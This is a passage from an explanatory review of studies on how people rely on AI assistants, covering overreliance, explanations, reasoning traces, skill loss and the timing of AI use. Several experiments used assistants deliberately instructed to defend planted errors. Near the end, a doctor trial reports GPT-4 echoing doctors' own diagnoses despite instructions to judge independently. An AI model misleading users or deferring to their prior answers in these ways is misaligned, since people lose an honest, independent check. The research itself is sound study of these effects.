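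Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they got feedback. When they were told the correct answers, consistently right assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This suggests that the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment did more than add to the effect of the money.

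The assistants' arguments did not help students recognize false answers either. In the first experiment, students accepted false answers about as often as true ones (82% and 76%, a difference that could be due to chance). An ordinary assistant is not instructed to mislead its user, so it would probably be less persuasive when wrong. But it also makes errors that are harder to notice than four wrong answers in a row.

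Many people who use an assistant for analysis are like the group without feedback. The city employee might not find out for years whether the assistant's traffic estimate was right, and by then many other things will have affected the traffic.

### What careful users do differently

An accepted error shows that someone relied too much on an assistant but not how it happened. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people while they worked with GPT-4. The researchers had planted errors in its answers to three tasks, each with a limit of 15 minutes:

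- **Ranking survival items.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The assistant defended a wrong ranking, for example by claiming that matches were crucial on the moon.
- **Summarising an article.** The assistant's summary of a 700-word scientific article had 11 small factual changes. One was that sneezing flushes out "cells", where the article had "particulates".
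- **Planning a trip to Copenhagen.** The assistant's suggestions had 20 errors that people could check online, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in the city.

Liu and colleagues scored people by how many of the errors remained in their finished work or, for the ranking task, by how much worse they did with the assistant than without it. They then used software to group similar stretches of activity and looked for groups whose members had especially high or low scores.

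Careful users tended to read the task first. In the summary and trip tasks, they scrolled through the instructions or the article near the start, sometimes pausing, without switching to the assistant. Several said they had formed a rough idea of the answer first, and one wrote, "I had a rough outline in my mind".

Careless users copied more of the assistant's text and edited it less. In the trip task, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while careful users copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes changed the text afterwards. In the ranking task, careless users switched between the assistant and the form for each item. Careful users read the assistant's answer once and then ranked the items on their own. One careful user asked the assistant about conditions on the moon and how each item might be useful, instead of asking for a ranking.

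The most worrying pattern involved nine people in the ranking task who did have doubts. They stopped to think and then questioned the assistant, with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?". The assistant had been instructed to stand by its errors, and they tended to accept the plausible justification it gave. They were checking their doubts with the same source that had misled them. The employee who doubts a traffic figure would do better to open the study it came from than to ask the assistant whether it is sure.

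The experiment can't show that these habits cause people to miss errors. People who know more about a subject may both read more carefully and spot more mistakes, and someone short of time may paste text without trusting it. Some patterns come from small groups, and the researchers had to interpret what the clicks meant. They think they have too little data to build a model that predicts who will miss an error. But the recordings show that two people with the same assistant can work in very different ways.

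### Explanations and sources

The form of an answer can also affect how likely people are to accept it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults to answer eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had written these answers in advance with the help of GPT-4o, and half were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

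| What accompanied the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with the assistant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

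When the assistant gave no explanations or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have favoured the wrong answer anyway. The table therefore overstates how often the assistant misled people, but comparing its rows is still informative.

Sources helped even though people clicked on one only about a quarter of the time. Some people who clicked found that the source contradicted the answer, and 45 participants said they had rejected an answer for this reason. But the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would not offer the same protection and might make a wrong answer look more credible.

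The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. For an assistant that is right with probability p, the figures imply these average scores:

sources only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)  
explanation and sources: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

Showing only sources works better when the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time, and showing sources with explanations works better above that. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would average about 74% correct with sources and explanations, and 69% with sources alone. So explanations from a good assistant raise the number of correct answers, even though people accept more of its errors. Designers who care most about rare, serious errors might still prefer to show only the sources.

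An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, but concluded that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, when those figures make it just under half. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But with only three such cases, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions. The contradictions were also easy to spot, whereas one between distant pages of a technical report would be harder to notice.

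### Does seeing the model's reasoning help?

Many assistants now display some of the text that a model produces before it answers, often called its reasoning trace. The trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, which limits its use as a check. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displaying the trace helps. The study gave 559 people ten problems like those in the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and required them to consult an assistant on each one. The researchers had chosen the problems so that the assistant would get five right and five wrong.

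One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another also saw a short summary of its reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| Average | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the assistant (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

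The summary made people trust the assistant more but did not improve their scores. The full reasoning raised trust by about the same amount, but people who saw it solved fewer problems than people who saw only the answers (d = −0.54).

The first comparison is fair because both groups used GPT-5. The second is less clear because the third group used a different model. GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It got the same number of problems right as GPT-5, but its explanations may have been harder to follow or more misleading than GPT-5's. The button was another difference between the groups.

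People's own accounts suggest that the model's full reasoning often replaced theirs. About 35% of those who saw it said they had mainly taken the model's answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the summary. Another 10% found the full reasoning a burden, and one person complained that the responses were "so incredibly long". About 21% of those who saw the full reasoning said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's, compared with 29% of the summary group.

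The assistant solved five problems by itself, and half of its answers were wrong. All three groups did better than that, so people corrected some of its errors. They were much worse at judging how many errors they had corrected.

### Do people know how well they have done?

On average, people in this experiment overestimated their scores by about two problems out of ten. Their estimates were also almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 in the three groups. Fernandes and colleagues had earlier reported that AI can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging it.

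People were slightly better at judging individual answers. On a 100-point scale, they were about five or six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was a weak guide to which answers to check again.

People may have overestimated their scores partly because they reasonably expected the assistant to get about eight problems out of ten right, and so guessed that they had solved eight too. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked problems the assistant often got wrong. The experiment also had no group without AI, and people often overestimate how well they have done on difficult tests even without help. So the results show that people using an assistant misjudge their work, but not how much of the error comes from the assistant.

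People also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested this with 1,237 people and 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming Olympic medallists, finding spelling mistakes and summarising an article. Some people predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Others did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o.

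People expected AI to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task. Tasks took about 58 seconds longer with AI than people had predicted, while their predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no significant difference to the easier ones. On a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added almost two minutes, mostly because they had to read a long and confusing answer.

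People did find the tasks easier with AI, rating the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake less effort for less time. If so, someone might keep using an assistant because it feels quick and never notice how long it takes to write the request and read the reply. The experiment did not test whether this happens over repeated use. The results also don't apply to long tasks such as reading ten documents, where an assistant could save hours.

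Someone who feels that the work went smoothly has little reason to check it. The findings of *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) fit this account. The study surveyed 319 office workers and other professionals, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability.

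The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may trust it most with routine tasks, such as tidying up an email, that need little critical thought. The survey also records how much people believe they thought, which may differ from how much they actually did. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the people who rated themselves highest at planning, monitoring and evaluating their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than the others.

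## What happens to people's own ability when the assistant is taken away?

If the city employee writes a good memo with an assistant and then answers the council's questions poorly without one, that doesn't prove the assistant did any harm. Someone who solves 90% of a set of problems with help and 60% without it may never have been able to solve more than 60% alone. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two earlier studies, one on writing tasks and one on data science, in which AI improved people's work while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they worked alone.

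To find out whether an assistant weakens people's own ability, researchers have to give it to some people, have others do the same work without it, and then test everyone unaided.

### Fractions and reading without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and then three more. For the first 12, 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every solution in advance, so people could type "answer?" and get the right one. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three. Everyone could skip problems and earned the same however well they did.

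People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by copying GPT-5's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55% with them included. That assumption is extreme, but the uneven exclusions make the first experiment weak evidence by itself.

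The second experiment fixed this problem. Its 667 participants attempted three easy problems before anyone had an assistant, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 12.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using GPT-5 | Solved by the control group | Effect size (d) | Skipped (GPT-5 group, control group) |
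|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% |

In the third experiment, people answered five reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test, and then three more without help. This gap was larger, but the experiment was much smaller than the second and had only one screening question.

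The last two experiments come close to comparing an assistant with a simple aid. In the second, the control group had the worked solutions to the three easy problems, which probably taught them little because everyone had already seen them. In the reading experiment, the control group had a list of general test-taking tips, which resembles a checklist. Neither group had an aid for the final questions. We therefore learn more from these experiments about the effects of using an assistant than about the value of worked examples or tips.

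People who had used GPT-5 skipped more of the final problems and also got more wrong. Liu, Christian and colleagues interpret the skipping as reduced persistence, but it would explain only about half of the gap in correct answers in each experiment, even if participants could have solved every extra problem they skipped.

The researchers suggest that an assistant that answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slower and harder, and gives people fewer chances to discover what they can do themselves. The experiments tested neither idea, and simpler explanations are possible. People who copied answers had less practice, and some may have resented losing the assistant in the middle of a task that paid the same whatever they did. Adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so the results probably reflect reduced practice and effort more than a loss of skill.

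### Asking for answers or hints

At the end of the second experiment, about 61% of the people given GPT-5 said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

The 11-point difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may reflect who chose each kind of help, so it doesn't show that hints are harmless and answers are not. Self-selection probably affected another result too. People who did not use the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group had help while practicing, so the assistant can't explain the difference. More likely, people who were good at fractions or enjoyed them were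 more inclined to ignore the assistant.

The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, which makes a large difference in basic skill less likely. But three easy problems can't distinguish a good student from an excellent one, or show who will keep trying after 14 problems. People were also asked how they had used the assistant only after they took the final test, so their performance may have affected their answers. A better test would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

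### Two kinds of assistant in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, came close to doing this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

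The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. Another could also chat with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. For each problem, this tutor also had the correct solution and a teacher's advice on common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results from which these adjusted averages come:

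| Average score | Textbook and notes | Ordinary GPT-4 chat | GPT-4 tutor with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Students who had used the ordinary chat scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the exam than those who had only books and notes. That is about 0.19 standard deviations, close to the effect in the second fraction experiment. The paper reports the difference as 17%, which looks larger because it is relative to a low average score.

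Students who used the tutor avoided this harm, but it did not help them on the exam either. Their practice scores were more than twice those of the students with books and notes, but any benefit on the exam was probably no larger than 2 points. They seem to have learned no more from solving many more practice problems with hints than the other students learned from solving fewer problems without hints.

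GPT-4 was also weak at math by current standards. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes could have misled students, which a more accurate model would fix. If so, students who used the ordinary chat should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems GPT-4 got wrong.

GPT-4's mistakes lowered students' scores during practice. Relative to those of students who had only books, their scores were about 45 points lower on a problem where GPT-4 always reasoned wrongly than on one where it never did. On the matching exam questions, the difference was only about 3 points, which could be chance. Weak evidence suggested that GPT-4's arithmetic mistakes did some lasting harm, but Bastani and colleagues conclude that students learned less mainly because they used the chat as a "crutch"; their most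 common message was "What is the answer?".

The fraction experiments support this explanation, because GPT-5 had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. A more accurate model gives students fewer wrong answers to learn from, but it also makes copying more rewarding.

The students did not notice how the assistants had affected their learning. Those who had used the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

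### Programmers learning something new

Adults also have to learn on the job. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers who were using Trio for the first time. Trio is a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

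The programmers who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for those who had not. Anthropic, the AI company whose research fellowship supported the work, reports 67% for the second group, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 implies about 65%. The effect size is d = 0.74, but with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

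Programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, so they had more practice at it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups:

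| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

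The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, the highest score comes from two people, and people chose their own way of working. As with the hints in the fraction experiment, people who wanted to understand Trio might have learned more with any tool.

In one early online trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Some participants in the fraction and reading experiments may also have used outside help, even though they were asked not to.

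### Understanding one's own work

The employee facing the council needs to understand one particular memo more than they need to be good at analysis in general. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes an experiment on a similar problem, in which 35 students, academics and professional programmers had to find mistakes in code they had just produced. Each person wrote one short program with a chat assistant and another without it, but with access to search engines and forums. They read the description of a third program but did not write it. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

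The researchers then secretly put errors into all three programs and asked people to find them. People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in code they had never seen. On average, they took about two minutes to check their own code, two and a half for the assisted code and four for the unfamiliar code.

Using the assistant therefore weakened people's understanding of their own work, but they still understood it much better than a stranger's. It also cut the average time needed to write a program from about 25 minutes to 15. Saving ten minutes outweighs losing 30 seconds later, unless it matters that people missed about one more error in every 12. These programs were very short, and the drawbacks could be greater in a large system or a long report.

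The test measured memory as well as understanding. People said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering what they had originally written, compared with 34% in the assisted code. Those who relied most on generated code and pasted more of the task description into the chat took longer to find each error.

Newer tools often do more of the work than a chatbot does. The paper cites an experiment in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which can write and change files itself. Students who used the agent did much worse on questions about their own code.

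### Millions of mathematics problems

These experiments all created artificial situations. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot to get an answer to copy back, with graph problems, which are much harder to give to a chatbot because they involve reading and moving parts of a plot on the screen.

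After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, students began spending less time on word problems relative to graph problems. By autumn 2025, this relative time had fallen by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. The researchers had no record of who used AI. However, students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests but not in supervised ones, so it is unlikely that they had simply become quicker at solving them.

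The researchers then used 6,698 answers from supervised tests to measure how well students remembered material they had studied earlier. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly (odds of 1.5), that fall would bring them down to 53% (odds of 1.125). The plausible range is wide, from 46% to just under 60%.

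In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A change in the platform or its questions is unlikely to explain the results, since it should have affected supervised and unsupervised tests in the same direction.

The study can't prove that AI caused students to forget more. The data on study time and on memory come from separate sets of records, so they don't show whether the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. A general decline in reading ability could also make word problems harder, although it wouldn't explain why students solved them faster only when nobody was watching. Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything", but the data cover only mathematics.

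### Gains that last

People can also retain some of what they learn from an assistant after it is taken away. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, had 31 people judge the credibility of social media posts about climate change, first alone, then with an LLM assistant, and then alone again. People became more sceptical when they used the assistant and were still more cautious when they worked alone again. The researchers judged that some of the improvement in people's reasoning had also lasted.

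The experiment shows that people can lose access to an assistant without ending up worse than they started. But it compared people with their earlier selves, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Greater scepticism also does not necessarily mean better judgment, because someone who distrusts every post will reject the true ones too.

The evidence from mathematics is stronger. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant. However, participants did not have an open-ended chat in which they could ask ChatGPT for the answer.

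*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI adds anything to good teaching software, in a larger trial with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. All of them used a platform with videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor designed to guide them without giving direct answers. Some students in both groups had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This gave them a reason to understand their mistakes, because copying one answer would not help with the next question.

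The tutor made students slower but more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. In a test about a week later, students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised than students who had only the rule. This difference was borderline statistically significant and about as large as the benefit of having practised that topic at all.

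*One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, also found modest benefits. Students used the Khan Academy learning platform with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. They also had the platform's ordinary exercises, so it is hard to know how much the tutor added.

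These trials suggest that the harm in the Turkish school came from a particular way of using AI. But they don't show that an ordinary assistant helps people learn, because most assistants will give an answer to anyone who asks.

### The comparison with calculators

Classroom studies cited by Margondai and colleagues found that calculators made students better at mathematics. These studies are a good reason to doubt that people always lose abilities when a tool takes over some of their thinking, and they draw on far more research than the experiments with AI.

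But a calculator does less of the task. The city employee who wants to know how much traffic fell can use one to divide the new figure by the old. The employee still has to find the right figures and know to divide them. In the fraction experiments, people could get GPT-5 to do everything, including interpreting the question. An assistant used only to check the arithmetic might resemble a calculator, but the 61% of users who mainly asked for answers used it for much more.

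Margondai and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is reassuring about technology in general, but the link could arise because people in the early stages of dementia find computers harder to use and give them up.

### What surveys can show

Surveys that link AI to weaker thinking have the same problem. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich in which people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. Heavier users also offloaded more of their thinking, which accounted for much of the link.

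For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who used generative AI more in their coursework reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less desire to understand the material. The link was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower, on average, for each standard deviation increase in AI use.

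At least three explanations fit these findings. Using AI may make people think less. People who already dislike thinking hard may use AI more. Or something else may cause both, such as a heavy workload that leaves a student with little time to reflect and a strong reason to use ChatGPT. A statistical model can include arrows from AI use to offloading to critical thinking, but the researchers choose their direction. If everyone answers the questions only once, the data can't show which came first.

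Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found "associations rather than causation". Their survey also asked students to rate their own habits. The Turkish students misjudged what they had learned from a single session, so people's descriptions of how deeply they usually think may not be very accurate either.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. This gap alone doesn't show how AI affected their ability, because homework and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, and students often did better on homework before chatbots existed.

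### From one session to long-term skill

The fraction and reading experiments were randomised, so they can show that using an assistant caused people to do worse shortly afterwards. But they tested people immediately, with no follow-up, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. Someone who skipped a problem because unaided work suddenly felt tedious might be back to normal the next day, while a person who missed the chance to learn a method would still not know it, but could perhaps catch up with an hour's practice.

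We can't estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions. The harm might build up if students never learn the basics that later topics depend on, or shrink as they discover that copying leaves them unprepared for exams. The Turkish experiment covered four sessions in one semester, but each exam tested that day's topic, so its result is an average of four short-term effects.

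A few experiments tested people days or weeks after they studied. Three days later, the English pupils did worse on history passages they had studied with a chatbot than on those they had studied with notes. Choudhuri and colleagues describe an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks after studying. These results make it less likely that the whole effect is a brief loss of motivation. However, the experiments tested how well people learned new material, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

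In the fourth session of the MIT essay study, people who had written with ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it. This is sometimes taken as evidence of lasting harm, but the session had only 18 people, and not all of them had started with ChatGPT.

Long-term records can't easily isolate the effect of AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer generations of competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in ways consistent with AI use, but its tests could not establish that AI caused the change.

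The most discussed evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which doctors began using AI, though not a chat assistant, to help find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations without the AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. But the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. If the doctors had lost skill, other measures of their performance would probably have fallen significantly too, but they did not.

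The evidence from aviation is better established. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The city employee's work depends more on abilities like these than on fractions, but no experiment has yet followed analysts long enough to show whether an AI assistant weakens them too.

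## Is it better to think first and ask the assistant later?

One experiment varied when people could use an assistant during a single session of work very similar to the city employee's. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay justifying their decision.

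They worked from seven documents that differed in relevance, reliability and viewpoint. These included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet and a union resolution supporting the deal. An interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday had no bearing on the decision.

Some people had 10 minutes and others had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes, so only the 10-minute group was rushed. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person could use GPT-4o, with all seven documents loaded, for the first third of the time, the final third, the whole time or not at all.

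### Essays written in 10 or 30 minutes

Each essay earned a point for every valid argument from a list drawn up in advance, every reference to a document and every comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for every invented fact, writing error or repeated argument. An LLM marked the essays, and one of the researchers also marked 100 participants' essays by hand and mostly agreed with the LLM.

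After the essay, people wrote down the main idea of each document from memory. They got one point for each correct summary and half a point for a partly correct one. These are the adjusted averages:

| Assistant available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Recall (out of 7), 10 min | Recall (out of 7), 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
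| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the assistant from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes but the worst when given 30. The extra 20 minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for people who got the assistant late and 3.0 for those who never had it, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early.

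The evidence for this reversal is strong (p < 0.001), but the differences between individual groups are less certain. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The effect is clearer when the groups are combined into pairs, which is reasonable because the early and continuous groups both started with the assistant and the other two started without it. People who started with the assistant scored about 1.3 points higher with 10 minutes (plausible range roughly 0.5 to 2.2, based on the published standard errors) and about 1.2 points lower with 30 minutes (roughly 0.3 to 2.0).

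The evidence is weaker that a rushed person does better with an assistant than without one. Among people given 10 minutes, those who started with the assistant scored about 0.9 points higher than those who had none, but the range (−0.1 to 1.9) includes zero. The significant differences were in comparisons with the late group, which did worst. That group got the assistant with just over three minutes left, when they needed to finish writing, and 38% barely used it or avoided it.

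When people had 30 minutes, late access had one advantage, which was that their essays were less one-sided than those written without the assistant. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between an essay's number of arguments for and against the deal. This difference averaged 3.4 for people with late access and 4.4 for people without the assistant, although both groups made just over five arguments. If every argument counted as for or against, a typical essay written without the assistant had nearly five arguments on one side and fewer than one on the other.

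One participant read the documents, made a decision and wrote an essay before asking the assistant whether the city should accept the offer. The assistant listed points on both sides, and the participant then added to the essay that accepting would bring immediate financial relief. Eight people with late access to the assistant had at first argued only against the deal. They later added an average of about two arguments for it, all of which had also appeared in the assistant's replies.

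People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely reflected these effects. Those with 30 minutes rated themselves slightly higher than those with 10, but the timing of access to the assistant made no significant difference to their ratings. People with early access would have had little reason to suspect that they might have written a better essay by using the assistant later.

The scoring counts arguments and sources, so it doesn't show who made the wiser decision. The assistant's replies to people who had it throughout the 30 minutes contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, more than the average essay in any group. Few people pasted its text into their essays. Someone who only wanted a high score might have done better by copying more, but the score would then have been an even weaker measure of their own reasoning.

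Zhi and colleagues think that early use anchored people, meaning that the first information they saw pulled their later judgments towards it. Most participants asked the assistant to summarise or clarify the documents rather than make the decision, but the researchers suggest that this was enough to fix their ideas about which documents and arguments mattered. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the assistant throughout looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it.

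The researchers also counted the arguments each person gave that had not appeared in the assistant's replies to them. With more time, this number rose by about two for people who started alone and by less than 0.3 for people who started with the assistant. This difference is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because the assistant mentioned more of the valid arguments over a longer session, which left fewer for people to think of on their own.

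### Doctors who answer before or after the AI

Asking the AI first did no measurable harm in a trial of 70 US doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared asking first with thinking first, using a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to act as a collaborator. They reused the six written cases, one-hour limit and scoring system from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial.

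In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using their usual resources, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and decided whether to change anything. The AI also compared the two opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources only | 75% |
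| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher than with the usual resources whether they answered first or saw the AI first. Those who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, but this difference could be due to chance (plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

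The 75% comes from first answers that the doctors knew they could revise. Knowing this may have lowered scores in Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial, but it seems less of a problem here because the doctors without AI in Goh and colleagues' trial scored about the same.

Deferring to an AI that scores 87% will usually help a doctor who would otherwise score 75%, but doctors who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. After seeing the AI's opinion, doctors in the second group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The trial measured only assisted performance, so it can't show which order would leave doctors better at diagnosing without AI.

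Answering first also had an unexpected drawback: the doctors' answers influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's opinion. They compared the AI's diagnoses with doctors' initial answers in a sample of 58. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who sees the AI agree may therefore mistake the influence of their own answer for an independent second opinion. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is large.

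### Trying a problem before seeing the explanation

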